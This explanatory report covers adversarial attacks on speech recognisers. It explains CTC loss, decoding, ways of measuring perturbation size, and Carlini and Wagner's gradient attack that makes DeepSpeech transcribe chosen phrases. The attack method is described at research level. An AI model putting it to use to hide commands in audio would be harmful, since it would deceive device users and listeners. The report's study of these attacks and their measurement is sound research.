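# Perturbation-size loss terms and genetic algorithms in adversarial attacks on speech recognition

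## How a speech recogniser reads sound, and what an adversarial example is

Automatic speech recognition software converts speech into text. Phones, smart speakers, cars and captioning services use it, and since the 2010s most systems have relied on neural networks, which learn the conversion from large collections of transcribed recordings. Someone can make many kinds of neural network produce badly wrong output by changing the input so slightly that a person hardly notices. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In speech recognition, it is a recording altered so that the recogniser errs while a person still hears the original content.

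Two methods of making such recordings appeared in 2018. One follows the gradients of a formula that penalises large alterations, and the other uses a genetic algorithm to find alterations by trial and error. Both are easier to understand with a rough idea of how a recogniser turns sound into text.

### From samples to letters

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the main source for the gradient method, uses audio recorded at 16,000 samples per second. Each sample is a measurement of the sound wave, stored as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. One second of recorded speech is therefore a list of 16,000 numbers, and altering the recording means changing some of them.

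Most recognisers of the period converted these numbers into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum of each short slice of sound, before feeding them to the network. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) lists the steps. The software boosts the high frequencies, whose energy falls off quickly. It cuts the signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds, short enough for the sound in each to be fairly steady, and fades the edges of each slice so that the cuts do not add frequencies. A Fourier transform then measures the energy in each slice at each frequency. A bank of filters adds up that energy in bands modelled on human hearing, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. A last transform, usually applied after taking logarithms, turns the band energies into a short list of coefficients.

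This step discards information. Carlini and Wagner's set-up takes 50 slices a second, so each slice adds 320 new samples, but the step typically produces a few dozen coefficients per slice at most. Many different waveforms therefore produce nearly the same features, which caused trouble for early attackers who altered the features and then had to convert them back to sound.

How the network uses the features depends on the task. The simpler task is to recognise single words. Phones and smart speakers continuously run small models to detect a trigger word, and *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) introduced a dataset for building and testing such models. It contains 105,829 clips of 35 words, each a second long or less. The standard test has twelve possible answers: ten command words such as "yes", "no" and "stop", one label for any other word, and one for silence. The model processes the whole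 clip and returns a probability for each label, and the most probable label is its answer. Warden's best baseline model scored 88.2%, so it got 11.8% of clips wrong even without an attack.

A transcriber has to produce text of any length. The most important transcriber for this report is DeepSpeech, which Hannun, Case and colleagues built at Baidu (*Deep Speech*, 2014). Mozilla later reimplemented it as open-source software. The original takes spectrograms as input, while Mozilla's version, the usual target of the early attacks, computes MFCCs. For every slice, the network gives a probability to each letter from a to z, to the space, and to a special blank symbol, so one second of audio yields 50 sets of 28 probabilities. The Baidu original also includes an apostrophe. The network is recurrent, which means it carries information from slice to slice, so changing the sound at one moment can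 change the letters at another.

An attacker has eleven wrong answers to aim for with the word spotter, but far more with the transcriber, which allows over 10<sup>72</sup> different sequences of symbols for one second of audio. Many of these sequences produce the same text.

### The CTC loss

A speaker may stretch one vowel over a dozen slices, and the training data has no labels showing which slice belongs to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced CTC, the method DeepSpeech uses to learn without those labels. CTC is based on a rule that turns an alignment, a sequence with one symbol per slice, into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks (written ε).

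Suppose the network labels six slices a a b ε ε b. Merging repeats gives a b ε b, and deleting the blank then gives "abb". The order matters because deleting the blanks first would put the two b's side by side, and merging would then give "ab". A blank between the two l's lets the network spell "hello" correctly (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*).

Over six slices, 28 different alignments reduce to "abb". For a text of 50 letters spread over 100 slices, with no doubled letters, Hannun puts the count at almost 10<sup>40</sup>. CTC adds them all up. Write $y^i_k$ for the probability that the network gives to symbol $k$ in slice $i$. The probability of an alignment $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over the set $\Pi(p)$ of all alignments that reduce to it. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

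$$\text{CTC-loss}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Suppose a recording has two slices, and in each the network gives 0.6 to the blank (ε) and 0.4 to the letter a. Three alignments produce the text "a": a a (0.16), a ε (0.24) and ε a (0.24). Their probabilities sum to 0.64, so the loss for "a" is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Only ε ε produces an empty text, with probability 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. More probable texts have lower losses. A recording of realistic length has too many alignments to list one at a time, but a dynamic programming algorithm computes the exact sum efficiently by merging partial alignments that have reached the same point.

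Training software uses the gradient of the loss to make small changes to the network's weights so that the correct transcript becomes more probable. An attacker who has the network can instead keep the weights fixed, replace the correct transcript in the loss with a phrase of their choosing, and use the gradient to make small changes to the audio so that this phrase becomes more probable.

### Greedy and beam-search decoding

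The loss scores a given phrase, but to transcribe audio, the recogniser has to find the most probable of all possible phrases. An exact search would take far too long, so recognisers use one of two approximate methods.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each slice and reduces the result. It is fast, and it is often good enough because most slices have a clear winner. *Advancing Acoustic-to-Word CTC Model with Attention and Mixed-Units* (2018) describes typical CTC output as mostly blanks, with brief, confident spikes for the other symbols. But greedy decoding can go wrong even in the two-slice case. The blank is the most probable symbol in both slices, so a greedy decoder outputs nothing, although "a" is nearly twice as probable as the empty text.

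Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts at each slice, extends them all, and drops the weakest. The CTC version pools the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text, so it gets the two-slice case right if it keeps enough candidates. It can also use a language model, a separate program that scores how plausible a string of words is. In an example from Hannun and colleagues, the network alone produced "arther n tickets for the game", and the language model changed it to "are there any tickets for the game".

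The choice of decoder changes what an attack has to achieve. With a greedy decoder, the wanted symbol only has to score highest in each slice, by any margin. An attack on beam search has to make the whole target phrase outscore its rivals after the decoder has pooled the alignments and applied the language model, if there is one. The quieter of Carlini and Wagner's two attacks comes with a guarantee only for greedy decoding. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) switched DeepSpeech from its usual 500-candidate beam search to greedy decoding before they attacked it. A success rate "against DeepSpeech" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decoder was used.

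### What counts as an attack, and what the attacker knows

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the original recording $x$, sample by sample, to produce the altered recording $x + \delta$. The recogniser's output for $x$ is $C(x)$. An untargeted attack succeeds if $C(x+\delta)$ is any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is a target the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases $\delta$ has to be small enough that a person still hears the original, and how to measure "small" is a separate problem.

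An untargeted attack on a speech recogniser can succeed and still achieve very little. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a system that writes "test sentense" for "test sentence", which is technically an error but useless to anyone. They count a targeted attack as successful only if every character of the transcript matches the target.

Untargeted attacks on transcribers need a measure of how much damage they do, and the usual one is the word error rate (WER), the standard score for recognisers in general. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give it as

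$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the transcript, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. Set "arther n tickets for the game" against the seven words of the correct sentence. Two words are wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 3/7, or 43%. Insertions can push it past 100%. When the reference is what the speaker really said, an attacker wants a high rate. When the reference is the attacker's target phrase, he wants it at zero, so a figure for WER under attack means nothing until one knows which text served as the reference.

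Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and see the output. The literature uses "black-box" loosely, which hides a large difference in difficulty. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, call their attack black-box, but the model they query returns a probability for every label. Taori and colleagues also use the term, although they read the network's scores for each character. Both attacks are better described as having score access, which some authors call grey-box, because queries return probabilities or a loss value as well as text. An attacker can use these scores to tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before. When a model returns only text, most small changes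 leave the output unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

### Before 2018

Several groups had fooled speech recognisers before 2018, but none had made one transcribe an arbitrary phrase from a recording that still sounded like ordinary speech.

The most similar work was *Hidden Voice Commands*, which Carlini and other colleagues published in 2016. They synthesised sounds that devices accepted as commands but people could not make out as words. Listeners still noticed a strange noise, which, as Taori and colleagues point out, is a reason for suspicion. Other groups sent commands at frequencies that people cannot hear. Alzantot and colleagues do not count either kind as an adversarial example, because neither sounds to the listener like a harmless recording.

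*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to attack a network similar to DeepSpeech's successor, with a loss function that follows the word error rate more closely than CTC does. It worked well as an untargeted attack. In a listening test with about 100 people, listeners could tell the altered clips from the originals 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Recordings made to fool the group's own network also badly garbled the transcripts of Google's voice application.

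The group had less success making the recogniser output a chosen phrase. Starting from a clip about Saint Francis Xavier, they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier", which sounds much like the original, and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the output was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target. The group concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images.

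The features were part of the difficulty. An attacker using gradients needs to know how each of the 16,000 samples affects the loss, but the network receives features computed from those samples. Zhan and colleagues describe a standard way to avoid the feature computation, which is to alter the features and then synthesise a waveform from them. But the features do not determine the waveform, so the resulting sound may not preserve the alteration accurately. Alzantot and colleagues still listed this approach, for MFCCs, as an idea whose quality needed testing. According to Taori and colleagues, *Houdini* had the same problem and produced altered spectrograms, not altered raw audio. That is hard to reconcile with a listening test on sound files, unless the *Houdini* group converted the spectrograms back into sound. Gong and Poellabauer did perturb the raw waveform in 2017, using a network that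 reads samples directly, but their attack was untargeted.

Two attacks from 2018 handled the MFCC step differently. Alzantot and colleagues held that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through it, so they used a genetic algorithm, which changes the samples at random, scores the resulting candidates with a single-word classifier, and keeps and recombines the best. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient from the CTC loss back through the network and the MFCC step to the individual samples of the recording, and used it to minimise that loss together with the size of the perturbation. Their method needs complete knowledge of the model, but it made DeepSpeech output whole phrases of their choosing.

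## How the size of a perturbation is measured

Three attacks on speech recognisers appeared in January 2018, each with a different measure of perturbation size. Carlini and Wagner compared the highest peak of the perturbation with that of the recording. Alzantot and colleagues reported the number of bits they had altered in each sample. *CommanderSong* (2018), which hides voice commands in songs, reported a signal-to-noise ratio. Later papers added the correlation between the altered recording and the original. A program can compute all of these measures without a listener, but they can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders.

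### Peaks and bits

The maximum norm is the largest change to any single sample:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

One measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change it makes to any audio sample. Carlini and Wagner adopted this measure from research on images, where it is the largest change to any pixel. Samples in 16-bit audio are integers, so the measure is a whole number of units. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to detect adversarial recordings, set limits of 500, 1,000 and 4,000 units. These limits are hard to interpret without knowing the level of the recording, because a change of 500 units is much larger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one.

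The relative peak level takes account of this by dividing one peak by the other and expressing the result in decibels:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

Every factor of 10 in amplitude is 20 dB, and every factor of 2 is about 6 dB. The figure is negative when the perturbation has the lower peak, and a more negative figure means a quieter perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner define $dB(x) = \max_i 20 \log_{10}(x_i)$ and subtract the value for the recording from the value for the perturbation. The printed formula is missing an absolute value, which it needs because audio samples can be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. If one skipped the negative samples, a perturbation that ranged from −5,000 to +50 would be measured as if its peak were 50. The intended meaning is clear enough, but Hussain and colleagues printed the same formula three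 years later.

A perturbation measured at $x$ dB has a peak $10^{x/20}$ times that of the recording. Carlini and Wagner's first attack averaged −31 dB, a ratio of 0.0282, so on a recording that peaks at 10,000 the perturbation peaks at 282 units. Their quieter attack averaged −38 dB, or 126 units on the same recording. Hussain and colleagues give both measures for the same perturbations: 81 units and −45.3 dB, 500 units and −29.4 dB, and 1,000 units and −23.5 dB. All three pairs imply recordings that typically peak at about 15,000.

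Counting the altered low bits measures a perturbation by its maximum norm. The 8 lowest bits of a sample hold values from 0 to 255, so noise confined to them changes the sample by at most 255 units. On a recording that peaks at 10,000, this is −31.9 dB, about the same as Carlini and Wagner's average. On a recording that peaks at 2,000, it is −17.9 dB. The 255-unit cap is fixed, so the permitted noise is louder relative to a quieter recording. Alzantot and colleagues altered only a subset of the samples, and their paper does not give the size of the subset, so the energy of the noise cannot be calculated.

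### Energy

The squared Euclidean norm adds up the squares of all the changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \delta_i^2$$

The squared L2 norm of a perturbation is proportional to its energy. It suits gradient methods because every sample contributes to it, whereas the maximum norm depends only on the sample that is currently largest. Carlini and Wagner used the squared norm as the size term in their loss and bounded the relative peak level. The squared norm depends on duration as well as loudness, so two seconds of hiss have twice the energy of one second of the same hiss.

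The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the energy of the recording by the energy of the perturbation, so the duration cancels out:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Here a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, the reverse of the relative peak level. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, used this formula for attacks on software that removes background noise from speech. They capped the perturbation's Euclidean norm at the same value for every recording. In one setting the SNR averaged 12.9 dB over 100 pairs of recordings, with a standard deviation of 5.1 dB. A fixed cap makes some spread unavoidable because the recordings differ in loudness and length.

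Two perturbations with the same peak can have very different energies. For example, one second of speech might contain 16,000 samples and have a peak of 10,000. A click that changes a single sample by 282 units has a peak level of −31 dB relative to the speech. A steady hiss that changes every sample by 282 units, up or down at random, has the same peak level but 16,000 times the energy.

| Perturbation | Maximum norm | Squared Euclidean norm | Relative peak level | SNR |
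|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click of 282 units | 282 | 79,524 | −31 dB | 53 dB |
| Hiss of ±282 units | 282 | 1.27 billion | −31 dB | 11 dB |
| Click of 2,820 units | 2,820 | 7.95 million | −11 dB | 33 dB |

The larger click is 20 dB louder than the hiss when measured by peak and 22 dB quieter when measured by energy. Both rankings are correct, but an attacker who optimises one measure can score poorly on the other.

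This matters for work that quotes an SNR as its limit. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) turns a required SNR of $s$ decibels into an energy limit, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \|x\|_2 \, 10^{-s/20}$. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, a study of attacks that carry over from public speech recognisers to private versions of them, require at least 27 dB but enforce it sample by sample:

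$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \sqrt{\frac{P(x)}{10^{27/10}}}$$

where $P(x)$ is the mean power of the recording, the average of its squared samples. On the one-second recording above, no sample may change by more than 45 units. With the energy limit set to the same 27 dB, an attacker could spend everything on one click of 5,650 units, more than half the peak of the speech. The sample-by-sample rule is much stricter about clicks, although both rules guarantee 27 dB.

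An SNR is also an average over the whole recording, so loud speech can keep it high even when the pauses are noisy. Suppose half of a recording is speech with an RMS amplitude of 1,000, the other half is near-silence at 10, and a hiss at 50 runs throughout. The overall SNR is 23 dB, but it is 26 dB during the speech and −14 dB during the pause, where the hiss is five times as large as the sound it covers. Segmental SNR, which averages the decibel values of short slices, is 6 dB for the same file. *Dompteur* (2021), which describes a defence that tries to force perturbations into the audible range, used segmental SNR as a proxy for perceived quality and then ran a listening test.

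None of the measures so far depends on pitch. Shuffling the samples of a perturbation would turn a low hum into a hiss without changing its maximum norm, energy, relative peak level or SNR. But people hear some frequencies better than others, and the recording itself can hide added sound. Carlini and Wagner conceded that their metric "may not be a perfect measure of distortion", but argued that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible. That is surely true, but it does not establish how small the perturbation must be. More recent papers acknowledge the problem more directly. *SafeSpeech* (2025), which adds noise to protect voices from cloning, supplements its norm limit with an intelligibility score because the limit cannot fully represent what people perceive. *GhostWord* (2026) makes the same point about SNR before turning to human listeners.

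### Correlation with the original

Some papers report how similar the altered recording $y = x + \delta$ is to the original, using the correlation coefficient. Sound waves average out to roughly zero, so one can write it without subtracting the means:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|_2 \, \|y\|_2}$$

A value of 1 means the two waveforms have the same shape. Taori and colleagues reported an average of 94.6% for their attack on DeepSpeech. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani reported 0.97 to 0.98 for theirs in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018).

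These numbers are easier to judge as signal-to-noise ratios. Assume that the perturbation is uncorrelated with the recording, so that $\sum_i x_i \delta_i = 0$. The top of the fraction is then $\|x\|_2^2$, and the energies simply add: $\|y\|_2^2 = \|x\|_2^2 + \|\delta\|_2^2$. Squaring the coefficient gives

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2 + \|\delta\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2} = \frac{\rho^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

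The last expression is the SNR as a plain ratio, before the conversion to decibels.

| Correlation | SNR | RMS amplitude of the perturbation, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 27 dB | 4.5% |
| 0.98 | 13.8 dB | 20% |
| 0.97 | 12 dB | 25% |
| 0.946 | 9.3 dB | 34% |

In a recording that is "94.6% similar" to the original, the added noise has about a third of the amplitude of the speech, although the figure could be read as meaning that only a twentieth of the sound has changed. The correlation is this high because it depends on the energy of the noise, which is proportional to the square of its amplitude. Making the noise ten times smaller would raise the coefficient only from 0.946 to 0.9994. In the earlier example, the recording with ±282 units of hiss added has a correlation of 0.96 with the original, so a relative peak level of −31 dB and a "similarity" of 96% can describe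 the same file.

The assumption that the perturbation is uncorrelated with the speech is nearly right for random noise. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, and its chance correlation with white noise is typically about $1/\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or 0.0035. *Information* (2020) criticises a related formula in microscopy, for two noisy copies of one signal, because its users treated cross-terms that are zero on average as zero in every case. With this many samples, the difference is negligible for random noise. It may not be negligible for a perturbation shaped by an optimiser, which can partly cancel or reinforce the speech. In an extreme case, turning the whole recording down by 10% leaves its correlation with the original at exactly 1, yet the SNR is 20 dB.

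For a given correlation $\rho$, the smallest possible perturbation has norm $\|x\|_2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the SNR cannot exceed $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.946, this limit is 9.8 dB. A recording with that correlation may be noisier than the table suggests, but its SNR can be at most half a decibel higher than the table's. Taori and colleagues' figure is an average over many recordings, and individual recordings could be well above or below it.

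### Why figures from different papers do not belong in one column

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their altered recordings as "over 99.9% similar" to the originals, but they never define the percentage. Taori and colleagues list it as a cross-correlation, while Khare and colleagues instead take it to mean similarity to the target text. If it is a correlation, which the paper doesn't make clear, it corresponds to an SNR of at least about 27 dB under the assumption above.

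Taori and colleagues compare three attacks in a table row labelled "average similarity score", which lists 99.9% for Carlini and Wagner, 94.6% for their own attack, and 89% for Alzantot and colleagues. The 89% comes from a listening study and is the share of answers in which people still chose the original word, so it does not measure the similarity of two waveforms. The next row states the method behind each score, but a reader who looks only at the percentages is likely to conclude that Alzantot's clips were the noisiest, which the table does not support.

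Decibels cause similar confusion. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also take two other kinds of input, reports −11.48 dB for one attack. This figure is a scale-invariant SNR, which rescales the original to fit the altered clip as closely as possible and treats the remainder as noise. The noise therefore has 14 times the energy of the rescaled original. If the figure were misread as a relative peak level, it would mean that the perturbation's peak is 27% of the recording's. As an energy ratio, scale-invariant SNR equals $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$ for any perturbation. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) instead uses decibels for the intensity of the whole altered clip relative to the original. Adding uncorrelated noise at an SNR of 20 dB would give +0.04 dB on that scale.

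The same measure can give very different results for nominally the same attack. Hussain and colleagues ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, using the same 100 clips, and got an average of −45.3 dB where the original paper has −31 dB, a fivefold difference in peak amplitude. They chose from four fixed target phrases instead of using ten random transcriptions per clip, and they followed the public code, which by default leaves out the squared-norm penalty that the original paper describes. They also put the maximum distortion in Carlini and Wagner's examples at 100 units. At that distortion, an average of −31 dB would require recordings that peak near 3,500, but Hussain and colleagues' own table implies about 15,000. The 100-unit figure probably describes a different version of the attack than the published average does.

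Khare and colleagues reran Taori's attack with their own target texts and found a correlation of 0.99, or about 17 dB, compared with 0.946, or 9.3 dB, in the original. The rerun looks far quieter, but its transcripts ended almost as far from the targets as they began, and an attack can easily be quiet if it barely moves the transcript toward the target.

A fair comparison would need to use the same recordings, target phrases and recogniser, and report the success rate alongside the perturbation size. The audio for several of these attacks is public, so a reader can at least compute the same measure on all of those files instead of relying on the published figures.

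## Adding perturbation size to the loss function

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation that makes DeepSpeech output a phrase of their choice. They searched for it with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the audio by a small step in the direction that lowers a chosen number fastest. This method needs a single number that falls steadily as the attack improves. But the attack has two requirements, a quiet perturbation and an exact transcript, and the transcript is either right or wrong. Most of the derivation therefore rewrites the problem in a form that gradient descent can handle.

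### From a constraint to a weighted sum

Carlini and Wagner start from the problem as one would naturally state it:

$$\text{minimise } \; dB_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [-M, M]$$

As before, $dB_x(\delta)$ is the relative peak level, $C(x+\delta)$ is the transcript and $t$ is the target phrase. $M$ is $2^{15}$, the limit of a 16-bit sample. The condition on $M$ only ensures that the result is a valid audio file, and the program can enforce it by clipping any values beyond the limit.

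The condition on the transcript is the difficult one. Suppose the recogniser outputs "this is no place for you" and the attacker wants a different transcript. Changing one audio sample by a single unit will almost certainly leave the transcript unchanged, so the slope is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. At the rare points where the transcript does change, it jumps, so the slope is undefined.

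The usual remedy, which Carlini and Wagner took from research on images, is to drop the condition and add a penalty for missing the target:

$$\text{minimise } \; dB_x(\delta) + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t)$$

The constant $c$ weights reaching the target against keeping the perturbation quiet, and a larger $c$ gives more weight to the target. Ideally, the loss $\ell$ would be zero or negative when the transcript equals the target and positive otherwise. This is easy to arrange for an image classifier, which gives each label one score, but harder for a transcriber, which has to decode the network's output into text. Carlini and Wagner therefore began with the CTC loss, which has a usable gradient.

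The CTC loss meets only half of the requirement. A loss of zero means that the target phrase has probability 1, so the transcript must be correct. But the transcript can become correct long before the loss reaches zero. In the two-slice example from the first section, "a" was already the most probable text at a loss of 0.45. In an attack that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript was correct once the loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is enough if every other phrase is even less probable. The optimiser cannot tell from the loss when the transcript becomes correct, so it keeps lowering the loss, which makes the perturbation louder. Carlini and Wagner accepted this at first because the result still fools the recogniser, even though it is louder than necessary.

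*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), their earlier work on images, shows more clearly how much $c$ matters. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest $c$ that worked, which they found by a modified binary search. The resulting change was within 5% of the smallest they could find with any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

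Those values do not carry over to audio, because $c$ also has to compensate for the difference in units between the two terms. One second of hiss at ±282 units has a squared norm of 1.27 billion, so $c$ would have to be over ten million for a CTC loss of 100 to contribute as much. A value of $c$ is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the audio and the exact size term.

### Why the search oscillates

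The weighted sum still contains the relative peak level, which causes a second problem. The gradient of the peak pushes down only the largest sample and has no effect on the others, even those that are almost as large.

Suppose a perturbation has two samples, at 100 and 99 units. Each step of the search lowers the largest sample by 3 units to reduce the peak, while the attack term raises both samples by 1.5 units because that brings the transcript closer to the target. After one step the samples are at 98.5 and 100.5. The second is now the largest, so the next step lowers it, and the samples end up at 99 and 100. The search can go on like this forever without making the perturbation any quieter. A real recording has 16,000 samples a second, and thousands of them may be close to the peak.

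Carlini and Wagner had met this oscillation on images. For audio they replaced the peak in the sum with the squared norm, which pushes down every sample in proportion to its size, and moved the peak into a separate limit:

$$\text{minimise } \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The bound $\tau$ on the perturbation's peak starts high enough for the attack to succeed easily. Each time the attack succeeds, the program lowers $\tau$ and continues from the current perturbation, until it can no longer find one that works. The bound is easy to enforce, unlike the condition on the transcript, because the program only has to cut back any sample that exceeds it.

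### How the loop runs

In each pass, the program computes the MFCCs of the current altered recording, runs the network on them, and calculates the CTC loss for the target phrase. It then works backwards to find how a small change to each sample of the recording would affect the loss. This is possible because every stage of the MFCC computation has a derivative and the chain rule combines them, though other researchers had thought it impractical. Carlini and Wagner's released code rebuilds DeepSpeech's MFCC computation in TensorFlow, a software library that calculates such derivatives automatically.

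The code also shows why the attack has to treat the recording as a whole. The feature slices are 512 samples long and start every 320 samples, so many samples fall into two slices. The network then looks at 19 slices at a time, and its recurrent layers carry information beyond those 19. A change to one sample can therefore help one letter of the target and harm another. This attack adjusts all the samples together, whereas the earlier hidden voice commands were built one slice at a time.

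The adjustment uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Carlini and Wagner ran it with a learning rate of 10 for at most 5,000 steps. They also tried the fast gradient sign method, which changes every sample by the same amount in a single step and works well on images. Moving in that direction at first reduced the loss faster than moving towards a known adversarial example, but the loss soon levelled off. One step could cause a transcription error but could not produce a chosen phrase. They attributed this to the strong non-linearity of the MFCC step and the recurrent layers.

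The lowering of the bound is simple arithmetic. Suppose it starts at 500 units and the program multiplies it by 0.8 after each success:

| Successes so far | Bound, in units | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 dB |
| 1 | 400 | −1.9 dB |
| 2 | 320 | −3.9 dB |
| 3 | 256 | −5.8 dB |

When the bound drops from 500 to 400, the program must reduce the perturbation to fit. This may spoil the transcript, and the optimiser then spends the next steps trying to repair it within the new limit. If it succeeds, the bound drops to 320. If it runs out of steps first, the program returns the last perturbation that worked, though a longer search might have found a quieter one.

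Hussain and colleagues used these settings, a starting bound of 500 and a factor of 0.8, in their tests of defences. On an undefended DeepSpeech they ended with a mean peak of 81 units, close to the 84 units that eight reductions give. Carlini and Wagner's released code starts at 2,000. If the perturbation already lies well inside the bound, the code first lowers the bound to the perturbation's peak, then applies the factor. According to a comment in the code, a factor closer to 1 gives a better result but takes longer. In their image attack, Carlini and Wagner had used 0.9, which lowers the bound by about 0.9 dB at a time and would need 17 reductions to get from 500 units to 83.

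### What the weight and the bound each do

The formula has both a size term and a bound, but Hussain and colleagues' average of −45.3 dB suggests that the bound alone can account for most of the perturbation's quietness. Their loss had no squared norm, so $c$ had no second term to balance. Their result shows that an attacker can reach a very low peak without the squared norm, but not that including it makes the results worse. Their target phrases were different, and according to a warning in its instructions, the released code is not the code behind the paper.

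The squared norm should matter more for energy. If the bound is the only constraint, nothing pushes samples below the limit, and the optimiser may drive thousands of them right up to it. The result would be something like the hiss in the last section's table, which has a low peak but a lot of energy. Neither Carlini and Wagner nor Hussain and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio for these perturbations, so we can't tell from their figures how much energy the term saves.

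Later papers describe the loop differently. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), a defence paper, calls the attack "unbounded" and puts the weight on the size term instead of the CTC loss. The program keeps adjusting this weight to find the smallest perturbation that works, which is closer to the search for $c$ in the image paper. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) gives the original formula, with $c$ and a shrinking $\tau$, and uses the attack because so many researchers had adopted it. Both versions look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, but comparing results from two papers requires knowing which version each one ran.

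### What the attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences. For each clip, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random as targets. All 1,000 attacks produced the target transcript exactly. The perturbations averaged −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

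The 100% is less informative than the −31 dB. The bound starts as high as necessary, and the researchers excluded targets that the network could not output for a clip of that length, so there was little to stop the attack from succeeding eventually. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* makes this point too: for an attack that keeps searching until it works, the interesting result is how small a perturbation it ends up with. (The same paper then credits Carlini and Wagner with signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 40 dB, although the figures in the original are peak levels.)

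Perturbation size also varied widely around the average. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, so relative to the recording, the loudest perturbations in that range peaked about 32 times as high as the quietest. On a clip that peaks at 10,000 units, they would peak at 1,778 and 56 units. A claim that the attack is "nearly inaudible" may therefore be true of the quietest perturbations but not the loudest.

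Text length explains part of the spread. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, while a longer original sentence made the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner found that the two effects roughly cancelled out, but this result was not statistically significant.

One attack took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti, an ordinary graphics card of the time. Processing ten recordings at once cut the time to a few minutes per recording, though each then needed some individual fine-tuning.

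The optimiser works with fractions, but the sound file stores whole numbers, and rounding can undo a finely balanced perturbation. Adding a little random noise to the audio during the search prevents the optimiser from relying on such fine differences. Much stronger disturbances, such as added noise or MP3 compression, made the basic attack fail, and the perturbation had to be louder to withstand them.

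### Harder and easier targets

Carlini and Wagner also varied the task, and the size of the perturbation changed a great deal.

| Original audio | Target | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Another sentence | −31 dB on average |
| Speech | Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB on average |
| Classical music | A sentence | −20 dB on average |
| Speech | Silence | Below −45 dB |

DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per slice, which limits it to 50 characters a second. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 15, counting the spaces. At the maximum rate, every slice has to produce a separate character of the target text. This leaves no room for blanks, so only one alignment gives the target text, and a word with a double letter, such as "hello", is impossible. The attack still worked at this rate, but the perturbation's peak was more than four times as high as for ordinary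 targets.

For the music test, the researchers used five-second clips of classical music without speech, with sentences from Common Voice as targets. The method was the same, but it needed 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They call the distortion "slightly larger", which understates an increase of 11 dB.

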